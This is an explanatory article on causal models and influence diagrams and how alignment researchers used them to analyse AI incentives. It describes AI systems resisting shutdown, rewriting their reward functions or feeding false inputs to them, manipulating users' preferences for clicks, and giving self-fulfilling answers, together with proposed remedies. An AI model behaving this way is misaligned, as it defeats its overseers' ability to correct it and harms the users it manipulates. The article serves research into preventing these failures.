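# Causal Models in AI Alignment Research: How They Were Adopted and Disputed

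## Causal models, influence diagrams and the interventionist account of causation

A causal model is a mathematical description of which features of a system depend on which others, and of what would happen if someone changed one of them from outside. Causal graphs go back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, but AI researchers mostly use the version developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users want. Some alignment researchers began using causal models to describe AI agents around 2010, and this work became a research programme in 2019. In the Oxford thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls talking with Tom Everitt that year about Pearl's models and how they might apply to AI safety. Others in the field rejected the models, reworked them or considered them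 irrelevant. To follow these disputes, a reader needs to understand Pearl's graphs, the operation of intervening on them, the older diagrams that decision analysts used to represent choices, and the philosopher James Woodward's account of what makes something a cause.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose that air pressure is equally likely to be low or high. Let Z = 1 if the pressure is low, X = 1 if a barometer reads "low", and Y = 1 if there is a storm. The barometer reading and the weather each match the pressure with probability 0.9, and their mismatches are independent. The barometer has no effect on the weather.

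A *Bayesian network* for this case consists of a graph and some tables. The graph has an arrow from Z to X and another from Z to Y. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its *parents*, the variables whose arrows lead into it. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete outcome:

P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | z).

Larger networks follow the same rule, with one factor P(v | parents of v) for each variable v, and their arrows cannot form a loop.

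Someone who reads "low" on the barometer learns that the pressure is low with probability 0.9, so the chance of a storm is

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Someone who pushes the needle to "low" with a finger learns nothing about the pressure, which is still a fair coin. The chance of a storm is then

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside the system, cutting it off from its usual causes without changing the system's other causal relationships. Pearl writes the intervention that sets X to 1 as do(X = 1).

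A log of barometer readings, pressures and storms, however long, would not show the difference by itself. The graph X → Z → Y fits the same joint distribution, because P(x) P(z | x) P(y | z) equals P(z) P(x | z) P(y | z) for every outcome. Read causally, though, that graph implies that pushing the needle changes the pressure, and that do(X = 1) brings a storm with probability 0.82. Both graphs are Bayesian networks for the data, but only X ← Z → Y is a *causal* Bayesian network, which must also predict the effects of interventions correctly.

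A *structural causal model* replaces the tables with functions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a quadruple ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. V is the set of variables that the model explains, and U is a set of background or noise variables whose values are determined outside the model. F contains one function for each variable in V, of the form v ← f(parents of v, noise for v), and P(U) is a probability distribution over the noise. All the randomness comes from U, whose values determine those of V. In the barometer example, the noise term for X is 1 with probability 0.1, and X equals Z when the noise is 0 and the opposite of Z when it is 1. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. The probability of Y = y under the intervention is the total probability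 of the noise settings for which the altered functions yield y.

An observed association can even have the opposite sign from the effect of an intervention. In a worked example by Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take a certain drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone had to take it, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug harms patients who lack a natural resistance to the disease, but doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant patients show, so it helps most of the people who take it.

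### Why counterfactuals need more than a graph

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which his note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* illustrates with everyday cases. Questions of *association* include what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. Questions of *intervention* include whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. Whether the aspirin stopped the headache is a *counterfactual* question, because it concerns what would have happened to the same person without the pill. A model that can be used to answer counterfactual questions can also be used to answer the other two kinds, but the reverse does not hold.

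A causal Bayesian network is enough for association and intervention but too coarse for counterfactuals. Carey's example of a sprinkler and a patch of grass, given here with simpler numbers, shows why. In model A, nine patches in ten are healthy exactly when the sprinkler is on, and the tenth is healthy exactly when it is off. In model B, eight patches in ten are healthy exactly when the sprinkler is on, one is always healthy and one never is. Both models have the same graph, a single arrow from sprinkler to grass. In both, turning the sprinkler on makes 90% of patches healthy and turning it off leaves 10% healthy, so no experiment on sprinklers and grass could distinguish them.

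Would a healthy patch whose sprinkler is on have been healthy with the sprinkler off? Under model A the answer is certainly no, because every patch that is healthy with the sprinkler on needs it. Under model B the probability is 1/9, because one of the nine patches that are healthy with the sprinkler on would have been healthy anyway. The calculation uses the evidence to update the probabilities of the noise terms, replaces the function for the sprinkler with "off", and works out the grass again with the updated noise. A graph with probability tables has no noise terms to update, so answering this kind of question also requires the functions.

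Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the sprinkler case is the normal one. If a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, then with probability 1 the complete facts at one level do not answer every question at the next. The exceptions have measure zero. They include models in which Y copies X without any noise, where experiments answer every counterfactual question about the pair. Causal inference from data is still possible, but it needs some assumption that the data do not contain, usually a graph.

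Many counterfactuals are also impossible to check. In the drug example, one may ask whether the patients who went untreated and died would have lived had they taken the drug. The model's answer is about 2%, but nobody can go back and treat those patients to test it. A *cross-world* counterfactual like this one compares what happened with what would have happened to the same case under a different intervention, and nobody can observe both. Experiments can often set upper and lower bounds on such a quantity, as Carey notes, but they can determine its value only in special cases.

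### Influence diagrams

Decision analysts, who advise on choices under uncertainty, were drawing related graphs by the 1970s. The standard reference is a 1984 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson on the *influence diagram*. Such a diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes, drawn as ovals, are random variables with probability tables. Decision nodes, drawn as rectangles, are variables whose values an agent chooses. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, hold the numbers whose sum the agent tries to maximize. An arrow into a chance or utility node means dependence, as in a Bayesian network. An arrow into a decision node, called an *information link*, means that the agent knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from when choosing.

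The tutorial slides for *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) turn the sprinkler network into such a diagram. Rain and the sprinkler both still affect the grass, but an agent now controls the sprinkler, and the arrow from rain to sprinkler means that the agent sees the weather before choosing. The agent's *policy* is a rule that assigns a choice, or a probability for each choice, to every state of the weather. Once the policy is fixed, the diagram becomes an ordinary Bayesian network, and one can compute the expected utility. In the simpler version without rain, where utility is 1 for healthy grass and 0 otherwise, the policy "always on" has an expected utility of 0.9 in either of the two models above.

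The diagrams appealed to analysts because they were compact, whereas a decision tree grows exponentially because it branches at every choice and observed event. But the original presentation was loose. Smith (1989), in *Influence Diagrams for Statistical Modelling*, made Howard and Matheson's results rigorous by deriving them from three properties of conditional independence. The retrospective *Influence diagrams* (2005), in the journal *Decision Analysis*, attributes the first version's mild influence to a lack of formal underpinning.

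A plain influence diagram is causal only for its decisions. It shows the consequences of choosing one policy over another, but not the effects of intervening on a chance node. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid added nodes that represent interventions, so that the diagram could show those effects too. Alignment researchers use two versions of the result. A *causal influence diagram* is a causal Bayesian network in which some nodes are decisions, which have no probability table until a policy supplies one, and others are utilities. A *structural causal influence model* also has functions and noise terms, so it can be used to answer counterfactual questions.

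Carey cites Dawid's 2002 paper as a source for both ideas. Dawid (2014) recommends doing causal inference without potential responses (the values a variable would take under different interventions) or deterministic functions, and considers this "more straightforward philosophically and mathematically". Bareinboim and colleagues name him as a sceptic about the counterfactual level. The alignment programme adopted his diagrams but restored the potential responses and deterministic functions.

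Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended influence diagrams to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. In their example, Alice wants a patio with a view of the sea, but a tree in Bob's garden blocks the view, and she may poison it. Bob cannot see whether she has, but he can see whether the tree looks sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice will know whether the doctor came when she decides about the patio. To choose well about the poison, she has to know Bob's rule for calling the doctor. Bob does not need to know her rule, because he can see whether the tree looks sick, and that is all the information that matters for his decision. Koller and Milch call this dependence of one decision on the rule behind another *strategic relevance*, and they give a test for it that uses only the graph. If the test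 finds no relevance, none exists, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. If it finds some, at least one game with that graph has it.

Koller and Milch also show that a diagram can be much smaller than the equivalent game tree. In their example, n landowners build in turn along a new road, and each sees only what stands immediately to the north. The diagram grows in proportion to n, while the game tree grows exponentially. Carey and the tutorial cite the journal version of the paper (Koller and Milch, 2003). Hammond, Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021) used the diagrams in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* and wrote software to compute equilibria in them.

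### Woodward's account of causation

One can calculate with Pearl's models without asking what a cause is. The philosophical view that fits them best is *interventionism*, set out by Woodward in a 2003 book, on which X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. Under its central definition, which Baumgartner quotes in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, X is a direct cause of Y relative to a set of variables V if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y or its probability distribution while every other variable in V stays fixed at some value.

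Most of the work lies in the word "intervene". An earlier theory by the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price had appealed to free action: A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Woodward's objection, in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*, is that freedom is the wrong property. An experimenter may look at the air pressure and freely decide to set the barometer to match. Needle and storm will then still go together, although neither causes the other. Woodward instead treats the intervention as a variable I with a causal position of its own. For I to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y, it must meet four conditions:

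- I is the only cause of X, so that X no longer responds to its usual causes.
- I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. A doctor who hands out a pill breaks this condition if the handing out itself makes patients feel better, as with a placebo.
- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The experimenter who consults the pressure breaks this one.
- I leaves every other cause of Y at the value it had, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

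The conditions for an intervention don't refer to human beings. A coin toss, a gust of wind or a random number generator can count as an intervention, and a deliberate human choice can fail to meet the conditions.

All four conditions use causal language, so the account does not reduce causation to anything else, and Woodward does not claim that it does. He denies that it is viciously circular, because checking whether something is an intervention on X with respect to Y requires knowing about other causal relations, but not whether X causes Y. Pearl's do-operator differs in taking the mechanisms as given and overwriting one of them, whether or not anything in the world could do so. Woodward requires that an intervention be possible, in the sense that one can describe it coherently and work out what would follow. The status of a causal claim when no such intervention is possible is less settled.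 On Baumgartner's reading, Woodward's 2003 definition makes the claim false, while a 2008 paper treats it as having no clear meaning.

The alignment researchers use a simpler version of Woodward's definition. In their slides, Carey and colleagues define A as a cause of B if an "externally generated intervention" that changes A would also change B. A is a direct cause, relative to a set of variables, if this holds with all the other variables in the set fixed. The slide does not name Woodward, and it uses the phrase "externally generated" in place of his four conditions.

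The standing objections to this framework are that an agent's decisions are not interventions, that the modeller chooses the variables, that it is not always possible to change one part of a system without changing others, and that nobody can test cross-world counterfactuals. For the last objection, Carey cites statisticians, chiefly Thomas Richardson and James Robins, rather than philosophers.

### The problem that invited these tools

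It is very hard to write down a goal that exactly captures success at an open-ended task. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal may serve that goal better by ignoring a shutdown instruction, or by preventing anyone from giving one. Staying switched on is then an *instrumental goal*, which the system pursues because it helps achieve its other goals. Carey and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Everitt, Hammond and colleagues compare such a system with an asteroid, which may be just as deadly but will not resist when people try to push it off course. A system may also use people as means to its goal. If a system that recommends articles or videos is rewarded for users' responses, it may get more reward by changing what they like than by finding what they already like. Both worries concern causal paths. The first path runs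 from a person's instruction to the system's action, and the second runs from the system's output, through a person's preferences, to its reward.

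## The case for reading an AI system's incentives off a causal diagram

### How the programme began

The first papers came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2019. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, asked which variables a system that optimises an objective would gain from observing and which it would gain from controlling. They showed that the diagram can often answer both questions even when the probabilities are unknown. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied systems that interfere with their own reward. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, compared proposals for building advanced AI safely.

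Carey remembers conversations with Everitt from that year, which took place at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a centre for research on long-term risks to humanity. These conversations overlapped with the DeepMind work. In the September 2019 version of the paper on agent incentives, Everitt and colleagues thank Carey, among others, for discussions or comments on drafts.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) argued that the 2019 definitions attributed too many incentives to agents. Under those definitions, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so, and a pilot has an incentive to observe the altitude, even if the sensors are beyond repair. The paper added two concepts that cover only what an agent can influence or respond to.

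In late 2020 Carey and Everitt founded what is now the Causal Incentives Working Group with other researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto. The group's first four papers, listed in a notice from FHI, include the work on games by Hammond and colleagues and a revised version of the reward tampering paper, which the philosophy journal *Synthese* accepted in 2021. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) merged the 2019 and 2020 work on incentives into a single theory. According to Carey, most later research on incentives in AI safety builds on it.

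### What the diagrams were meant to offer

Decision analysts drew influence diagrams to help people make better choices, but the working group used them to predict what a system will do once it is trained to maximise an objective. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues list four things such a prediction needs: the agent's decisions, its objective, the information it has when it decides, and the causal relationships in its environment. A diagram includes all four but leaves out the probabilities, the training algorithm and the system's internal workings. The group claims that many conclusions about incentives don't depend on these omitted details.

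A causal diagram is useful to a designer who has to judge a system before building it. Even if nobody knows how strongly a post sways its readers, the designer knows whether the reward depends on what readers do afterwards, because the designer wrote the reward. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal structure, but reply that much of it follows from design choices. The analysis also applies to a training setup rather than to one trained model. Carey and colleagues consider this its main advantage for questions of fairness, since one can ask whether a setup is likely to produce unfair models before testing any of them.

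The method predicts an agent's behaviour only if the agent is, in Carey and colleagues' words, "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. A chess player usually has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen, whether the player is a person or a program, but a beginner may fail to act on it.

The group also wanted a common vocabulary. Carey regards that vocabulary as the work's clearest success because the diagrams let researchers describe what tampering with rewards, manipulating users and resisting shutdown had in common. These worries had previously been separate topics.

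In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues make the stronger claim that one must know the causal relationships in an environment to infer incentives. They cite a 2019 paper by John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt, about people who adapt their behaviour to the classifiers used to assess them, as having shown this. Everitt, Fox and colleagues are less consistent in the later series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, which they begin by saying that "some" incentives require a causal model and end by saying that "most types" do. They list finding out which ones as a task for future research.

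### Four kinds of incentive

The definitions use the structural causal influence model, a causal influence diagram with functions and noise terms. In Everitt and colleagues' version, every variable has its own independent noise term, and every variable except the decisions has a function. The agent supplies the missing function, its policy π, which can use only the decision's parents (the agent's *observations*) and the decision's noise term, which allows for random choices. An optimal policy maximises E_π[U], where U is the sum of the utilities. The four definitions below apply to models with a single decision D, but that decision can be the choice of an entire policy for a long task.

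The paper's safety example is a system that picks posts to show a user and tries to maximise clicks. Carey and colleagues took the worry from Stuart Russell, who said such a system "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". In the diagram, the user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the system sees before it chooses the posts. The posts and the original opinions determine the user's influenced opinions. Clicks depend on the posts and the influenced opinions.

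Some invented numbers make the definitions easier to follow. Suppose that users prefer either sport or politics, with equal probability, and that the system's model of a user is right 80% of the time. The system can show sport, politics or outrage. Sport and politics leave the user's opinions unchanged, while outrage makes the user angry. A user who is not angry clicks 10 times on posts about the preferred subject, twice on posts about the other one and once on outrage. An angry user clicks 9 times on outrage and twice on anything else. Showing each user the subject the model predicts they prefer brings 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 clicks on average, while showing outrage brings 9, so the optimal policy is to show everyone outrage.

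A variable X has *value of information* if the agent could do better by seeing it before deciding. Write V*(X → D) for the highest expected utility that any policy can reach when the agent sees X, and V*(X ↛ D) for the highest it can reach when the agent does not. The condition is

V*(X → D) > V*(X ↛ D).

Seeing the user's original opinions would raise the expected clicks from 9 to 10, so those opinions have value of information. The model of those opinions has none, because the best policy is to show outrage whatever the model predicts. A model that was right 95% of the time would have value of information, because following its predictions would raise the expected clicks to 9.6.

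The graphical test for value of information checks whether learning X could give the agent any more information about a utility it can affect, given its decision and its other observations. Information can travel along arrows in either direction. A path is blocked if the agent already knows a variable on it, unless two arrows meet head to head at that variable. In A → B ← C, the path is blocked until the agent learns B or one of B's effects. If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are *d-separated*, and learning one gives no information about the other. X can have value of information only if it is not d-separated from the utility. In the recommender, a path leads from the model back to the original opinions and then forward through the influenced opinions to the clicks. If the system could see the original opinions directly, this path would be blocked and the model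 would become useless.

An observation that fails the test is *nonrequisite*, meaning that some optimal policy ignores it. Removing the information links from all such observations gives the *minimal reduction* of the graph, which two of the other tests use.

X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy makes the decision depend causally on X. In symbols, for every optimal policy there is some value x and some setting ε of the noise for which

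D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε),

where D_x is the decision that the agent would make after the intervention do(X = x), with its policy unchanged. The graph allows a response incentive if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D. With the 80% model there is none in the recommender, since the optimal policy shows outrage to everyone. With the 95% model, the system responds both to its model and to the opinions behind it. A designer would like an AI system to have a response incentive on its shutdown button.

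X has *value of control* if the agent would gain from choosing how X behaves:

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g} E_π[U_g],

where g is a new function for X with the same inputs as the old one. The graph allows this if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility. All four variables besides the decision pass. With the 80% model, control of any one of them would bring an extra click. The system could, for instance, make its model accurate, or give every user a taste for sport.

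Most of this control is beyond the system's reach, since it cannot choose what users believed before they logged on. An *instrumental control incentive* therefore covers only variables that the agent can influence. It exists on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is an observation and an alternative decision d for which

E_π*[U_{X_d} | observation] ≠ E_π*[U | observation].

X_d is the value that X would have taken under decision d, and U_{X_d} is the utility when X takes that value while the actual decision still has all its other effects. Everitt and colleagues explain this by imagining two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if changing the first copy changes the utility. The test for the incentive is whether a directed path leads from D through X to a utility.

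Suppose the recommender shows outrage, but the user's opinions stay as they would have been after sport posts. Clicks fall from 9 to 1, so the influenced opinions are subject to an instrumental control incentive. The incentive is also present with the 95% model, although the optimal policy then makes nobody angry. If the user had the opinions that outrage produces, clicks on the sport or politics posts would fall from 9.6 to 2. The incentive exists because the system's effect on opinions changes its score, and it can be an incentive to leave opinions alone. Side effects that don't affect the utility don't create this incentive.

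For the recommender's diagram, the four tests give these answers:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | possible | possible | possible | impossible |
| Model of those opinions | possible | possible | possible | impossible |
| Influenced opinions | impossible | impossible | possible | possible |
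| Clicks | impossible | impossible | possible | possible |

The danger is in the third row. To remove it, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the original opinions. (The 2019 paper had called value of information and value of control "observation" and "intervention" incentives, and the 2020 paper had left out the word "instrumental".)

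A variable can carry a response incentive without having value of information, and vice versa, as the paper's fairness example shows. A university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this imaginary cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, high school affects education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these, so it does not help the prediction. Seeing race would not help either, because the predictor already sees the high school, yet every optimal predictor responds to race through the high school. If the university hides the high school, seeing race would improve the predictions, but the predictor can no longer respond to it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy violates *counterfactual fairness*, an existing standard under which changing a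 person's race or gender must not change the decision.

### What the tests can prove

A graphical test of this kind is *sound* if any incentive it rules out for a graph is absent from every model with that graph. It is *complete* if any incentive it leaves open is present in at least one model with that graph. Koller and Milch's test for strategic relevance between players has both properties, and Everitt and colleagues prove that all four of their tests do too.

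The proof for instrumental control incentives is short. If no directed path leads from D to X, the decision cannot change X, so X_d = X for every d. If no directed path leads from X to a utility, changing X does not change the utility. In both cases U_{X_d} = U and there is no incentive, so the test is sound. To show completeness, take any graph with a path D → … → X → … → U. Let D be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The only optimal policy is D = 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under D = 0, the utility would be 0, so this model has the incentive.

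The result for value of information is harder to prove. By a known theorem, if two variables are not d-separated, some model makes them statistically dependent. But a utility can depend on X without the agent gaining anything from seeing X, because the best decision may be the same whatever X is. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen did not address this gap in their attempted proof from 1999. Everitt and colleagues closed it by constructing a model in which the agent does gain from seeing X, and two other teams proved the result independently in 2020.

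These theorems can rule out an incentive for every model with a given graph, but otherwise they show only that the incentive is possible. In the example of the recommender with the 80% model, the graph allows a response incentive that the numbers rule out. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. The tests also don't measure an incentive's strength. They give the same result for a recommender that would gain one click in a million from changing its users' opinions as for one that would gain half its clicks that way.

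Measuring an incentive's strength would bring back the problem of cross-world counterfactuals, because U_{X_d} combines the actual decision with the value that X would have had under a different one. Statisticians who study mediation use the same kind of quantity to define the natural indirect effect, the part of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Carey concedes that the definitions of response incentives and instrumental control incentives are both cross-world. This matters little if the graph is only used to check whether an incentive can be ruled out, but estimating the incentive's strength from data would require assumptions that no experiment can check.

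Carey and colleagues also warn that proving a system has no incentive to control X means little if another variable acts as a proxy for X, because an incentive to control the proxy may lead to the same decisions.

### Why every arrow has to be causal

The tests are reliable only if the diagram's arrows are correct, and data on an agent's behaviour may not be enough to determine them. An example in *Agent Incentives*, which Carey repeats in the thesis, uses three variables. The decision D is 0 or 1, and W always equals D. In the first model U = W + D, and in the second U = 2D. The two models produce identical data whatever policy the agent follows, because in both, either all three variables are 0, or D and W are 1 and U is 2.

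The two models differ when someone changes W alone. If D = 1 and an intervention sets W to 0, the first model gives U = 1 and the second still gives U = 2. Only the first graph has an arrow from W to U. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on W only in the first model, because with D = 1 the utility would drop from 2 to 1 if W took the value it has under D = 0. The paper says that W also has value of control in the first model, which is right provided W can take a value above 1.

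The influence diagram literature had often accepted a weaker standard. David Heckerman and Ross Shachter, who worked on the causal reading of influence diagrams in the 1990s, required only that the diagram show the effects of the decision correctly, so that every variable that responds to the decision is downstream of it. Both graphs meet that standard. It suited their purposes, since a person choosing D needs to know only what follows from each choice, and both models recommend D = 1. But it is not enough to determine why the agent chooses D = 1, and in particular whether its influence on W is part of the reason.

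Arrows upstream of the decision matter too. Suppose that Y determines W and that the agent sees W before it acts. Intervening on Y then changes what the agent sees and can change its decision. If the arrow is drawn from W to Y instead, the diagram fits the same data under every policy and still meets the weaker standard, but it implies that the agent could never respond to Y. Everitt and colleagues noticed this difference from the start, and they mention in a footnote to the 2019 paper that diagrams in the literature often meet only the weaker standard.

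This strong reading of the arrows is close to Woodward's notion of a direct cause, but *Agent Incentives* does not cite him. Everitt and colleagues take their account of intervention from Pearl, and they cite the philosophers Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines for the idea of a *soft intervention*, which gives a variable a new function instead of a fixed value. They argue for causal arrows in reply to decision analysts, and they reached that argument by asking what their own definitions required.

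### Tampering with the reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high reward. A *reward function* calculates the reward from the state of the world. In theory the function is fixed, but it is code running on a machine, and a capable system might find a way to change it.

The blog post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* illustrates the problem with an agent that is rewarded for moving diamonds or rocks to a goal area. The diagram has variables for the state of the world and the reward function at each step. Directed paths lead from the agent's first action to its later rewards through both. The intended route goes through the state, as the agent moves the objects. The other goes through the reward function, which the agent rewrites. Because the reward function lies on a path from a decision to a utility, the graph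 allows an instrumental control incentive on it. One could isolate or encrypt the function, but according to the post, that protection is unlikely to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable.

*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* distinguishes three forms of tampering. An agent may rewrite the code of its reward function, which researchers often call *wireheading*. If people's feedback trains the reward function, the agent may influence those people. Or it may corrupt the function's inputs about the state of the world, for example by holding a photograph of a tidy room in front of a camera.

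Researchers had already proposed remedies. In *current-RF optimisation*, the agent predicts where each course of action would lead and scores the results with the reward function it has now. It gains nothing from changing the function, because later versions do not affect the score. *Model-based utility functions* score the agent's estimate of the world instead of its raw inputs. In *uninfluenceable reward learning*, the reward depends on a fixed fact about what the user wants, which the agent can learn about but cannot alter.

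Everitt and colleagues drew diagrams of these proposals and found that they all work the same way. Each removes one or more causal links so that no path runs from the agent's decision through the vulnerable variable to the agent's objective. The inventors of the proposals had arrived at them without formal causal analysis. Everitt and colleagues turned the pattern into two sets of design principles, one against tampering with the reward function and the other against corrupting its inputs. They report that together the two sets stop both kinds of tampering from being instrumental goals.

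The diagrams also show where the remedies differ. Current-RF optimisation and model-based utility functions tie the objective to something the agent observed at an earlier step. The agent may make plans that it abandons once its reward function changes, and it has no incentive to learn more about what the user wants. Uninfluenceable reward learning ties the objective to a hidden variable, which gives the agent a reason to learn, but someone has to work out how the agent can infer that variable from the evidence. Everitt and colleagues expect the better choice to depend on the context.

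The shared pattern is good evidence that the diagrams capture what makes these remedies work. But people had found these remedies without diagrams, so the pattern is weaker evidence that anyone needs diagrams to discover one. Everitt himself had written about current-RF optimisation before the group began.

### Comparing plans for safe AI

The third 2019 paper applied the same method to whole proposals for safe *artificial general intelligence* (AI that can outperform people at a wide range of intellectual tasks). Everitt and colleagues found these proposals hard to compare because they start from different concepts and assumptions. They drew thirteen diagrams, starting with ordinary reinforcement learning and changing a few variables or arrows at a time.

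The opening example compares two methods for learning what a person wants. In *reward modelling*, people give feedback on the system's behaviour, and the feedback trains a model that issues the rewards. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and a system act in the same environment and work for the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, and the system must infer this from the person's actions. Both diagrams contain a variable for the person's preferences. In reward modelling, the preferences affect the reward only through the feedback, which also depends on what the system has done. A path therefore leads from the system's actions through the feedback to its later rewards, and feedback tampering would take this route. In the cooperative method, an arrow leads directly from the preferences to the reward and no arrow leads into the preferences, so the system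 cannot change what counts as success. The system also never sees its rewards, and may still be unsure at the end of the task how well it did.

A second family of proposals uses systems that only answer questions. In ordinary supervised learning, the system's answers don't affect which answers are correct, but they can once the system is in use. If a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, investors may sell and the company may collapse, which would earn the system a perfect score. The diagram represents this influence as an arrow from the answer to the state of the world, and the influence gives the system an incentive to choose answers that make themselves true. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed the *counterfactual oracle*, which removes this incentive by scoring each answer against what would have happened if nobody had read it. Its diagram has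 two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they do not, and the reward depends only on the second.

Other proposals deal with questions whose answers nobody can check directly, such as how to keep the climate healthy for a century. In *debate*, two systems argue for different answers and the one that convinces a human judge gets the reward, so the diagram shows a two-player game. In *iterated distillation and amplification*, weaker systems answer simpler sub-questions, a person combines the results, and a stronger system is trained to match the combined answer. The last diagram covers researcher Eric Drexler's *comprehensive AI services*. Drexler expects the main risk to come from large collections of narrow services rather than from any single agent. Each service has its own decision and utility, and its output can feed into the next.

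All thirteen diagrams treat something as an agent that maximises a utility. Everitt and colleagues call this utility "a kind of fiction". Many systems stop learning before anyone uses them, and they receive no reward after that. To justify the fiction, Everitt and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, on which it is legitimate to describe a system as pursuing a goal if doing so predicts its behaviour well, whether or not some part of the system corresponds to the goal. A system that has stopped learning may still act as if it were collecting the reward from its training, and if so, the diagram still predicts what it will do.

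They also say where the stance works badly. It hides the mistakes of systems with limited reasoning power and leaves out inputs that an attacker has designed to fool an imperfect system. It is hard to apply to a system that becomes less goal-directed after it modifies itself or breaks. It also fits Drexler's services awkwardly, because each service can pass for an agent but the collection as a whole does not.

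## Defining agents, intentions and deception with causal models

Before testing a diagram for incentives, a modeller has to decide which nodes are decisions, which are utilities and whose they are. In the papers of 2019 to 2021, modellers chose these labels themselves. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried to replace that choice with experiments. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The underlying idea, that agents are moved by reasons, comes from Dennett, whom Kenton and colleagues cite.

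### How an experiment can find an agent

In their smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice only with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and the mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 if it finds the cheese. Going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3.

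The causal graph of one trip is D → X → U. Kenton and colleagues give each of these *object-level* variables a *mechanism variable*, which holds the rule or probabilities that link the object-level variable to its parents. Here M_X holds p, M_U holds q, and M_D holds the mouse's decision rule. If someone changes q to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over many trips, the mouse will start going left. So there is a causal arrow from M_U to M_D, even though the cheese comes after the choice on any one trip. If someone moves the cheese on a single trip without warning, the mouse cannot adapt, and this counts as an intervention on U itself.

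The discovery procedure has four steps:

1. Find the arrows. For each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed by intervention, change the first and see whether the second responds. The mouse's rule responds to both p and q, but neither p nor q responds to the mouse's rule.
2. Find out whether the agent cares about a variable for its own sake. To test X, make the chance of finding cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. U has no further effects to cut, so the response to q survives this test.
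3. Find out whether the response serves a purpose. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. It then has no reason to respond to q, and the response disappears, as it should if the mouse was choosing for the sake of the cheese.
4. Label the nodes. An arrow between mechanisms that passes both tests runs from a utility to a decision. Here M_U → M_D passes, so U is a utility, D is a decision and X is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

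Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change in the mechanisms and that only decisions have mechanisms that adapt for the sake of something downstream. The proof therefore covers systems made up of ideal agents and parts that do not adapt in this way. Under weaker conditions, the procedure can still find decisions, but it may also label other variables as decisions.

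The procedure also fails on some systems that matter for alignment. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot share one utility, and *Discovering Agents* reports that the procedure merges them into a single agent.

### Thermostats and systems that have stopped learning

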